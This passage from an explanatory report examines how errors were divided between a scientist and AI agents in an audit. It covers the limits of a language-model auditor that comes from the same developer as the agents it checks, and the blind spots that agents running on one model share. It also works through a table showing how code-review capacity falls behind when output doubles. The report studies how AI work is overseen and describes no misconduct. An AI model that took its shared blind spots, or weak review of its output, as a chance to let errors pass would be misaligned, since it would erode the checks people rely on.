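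The 15% alone is an incomplete measure of the scientist's contribution. The agents could find many errors in code and logs, but several of those the scientist found could have spoiled the results. The agents may also all miss the same errors because they ran on the same model, just as a fleet of cars shares its software. Adding more of the same agents would then increase the amount of checking without catching those errors.

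The audit counts only errors that somebody corrected, so its figures show how the participants divided the corrections but not how many errors the team missed. If another 100 errors went unnoticed, the scientist caught 12% of all errors instead of 15%, and the agents' share was smaller too.

The auditor was also a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer as the agents it audited. To check its work, Luthra and colleagues gave all 392 corrections to two OpenAI models, which agreed with its full account, including who did what, in 84% and 79% of cases. A human annotator checked only 21 and agreed with 18. The researchers don't treat any of these judges as the truth. When two people sorted 60 messages by purpose, they agreed on just 57%. The broad division of labour is probably right, but a difference of a few percentage points between participants means little. The evidence also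 comes from one scientist at one instrument, and someone who knew less physics might not have noticed the plot.

### When output grows faster than review

Reviewers can fall behind without any sudden failure. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that output doubled in a study of 802 software developers. Twice as much output needs twice as much review, unless reviewers work faster or check less of it.

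Suppose a team produces 60 software changes a week and spends half an hour reviewing each one. One change in 20 contains an error, and a careful review catches 60% of the errors. The team's output then doubles:

| Changes per week | What the reviewers do | Review time | Errors missed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Review all of them carefully | 30 hours | 1.2 |
| 120 | Review all of them carefully | 60 hours | 2.4 |
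| 120 | Review half and release the rest unchecked | 30 hours | 4.2 |
| 120 | Review all of them in half the time and catch 40% of errors | 30 hours | 3.6 |

If the team spends no more time on review, its output doubles but the errors it misses triple or more. If it instead holds back unreviewed changes, it still releases 60 a week, and the backlog grows to 600 in ten weeks. This example leaves out correct changes that reviewers wrongly reject, which the earlier checking formula includes.

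A manager can't distinguish these cases by measuring output alone. A doubling in output shows that people and machines can produce changes faster, but the manager also needs to know how many changes are waiting, how long each review takes and how many errors turn up after release. Who does the reviewing also matters, because extra work for colleagues can cause resentment even when the team is more productive.

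Robotaxi staff can clear a backlog once the power returns, but a review backlog like this one never clears by itself, because another 60 changes arrive each week. The team can add reviewers, produce fewer changes, or reserve careful review for the changes that could do the most damage. The last option works only if someone can identify those changes before reading them closely.
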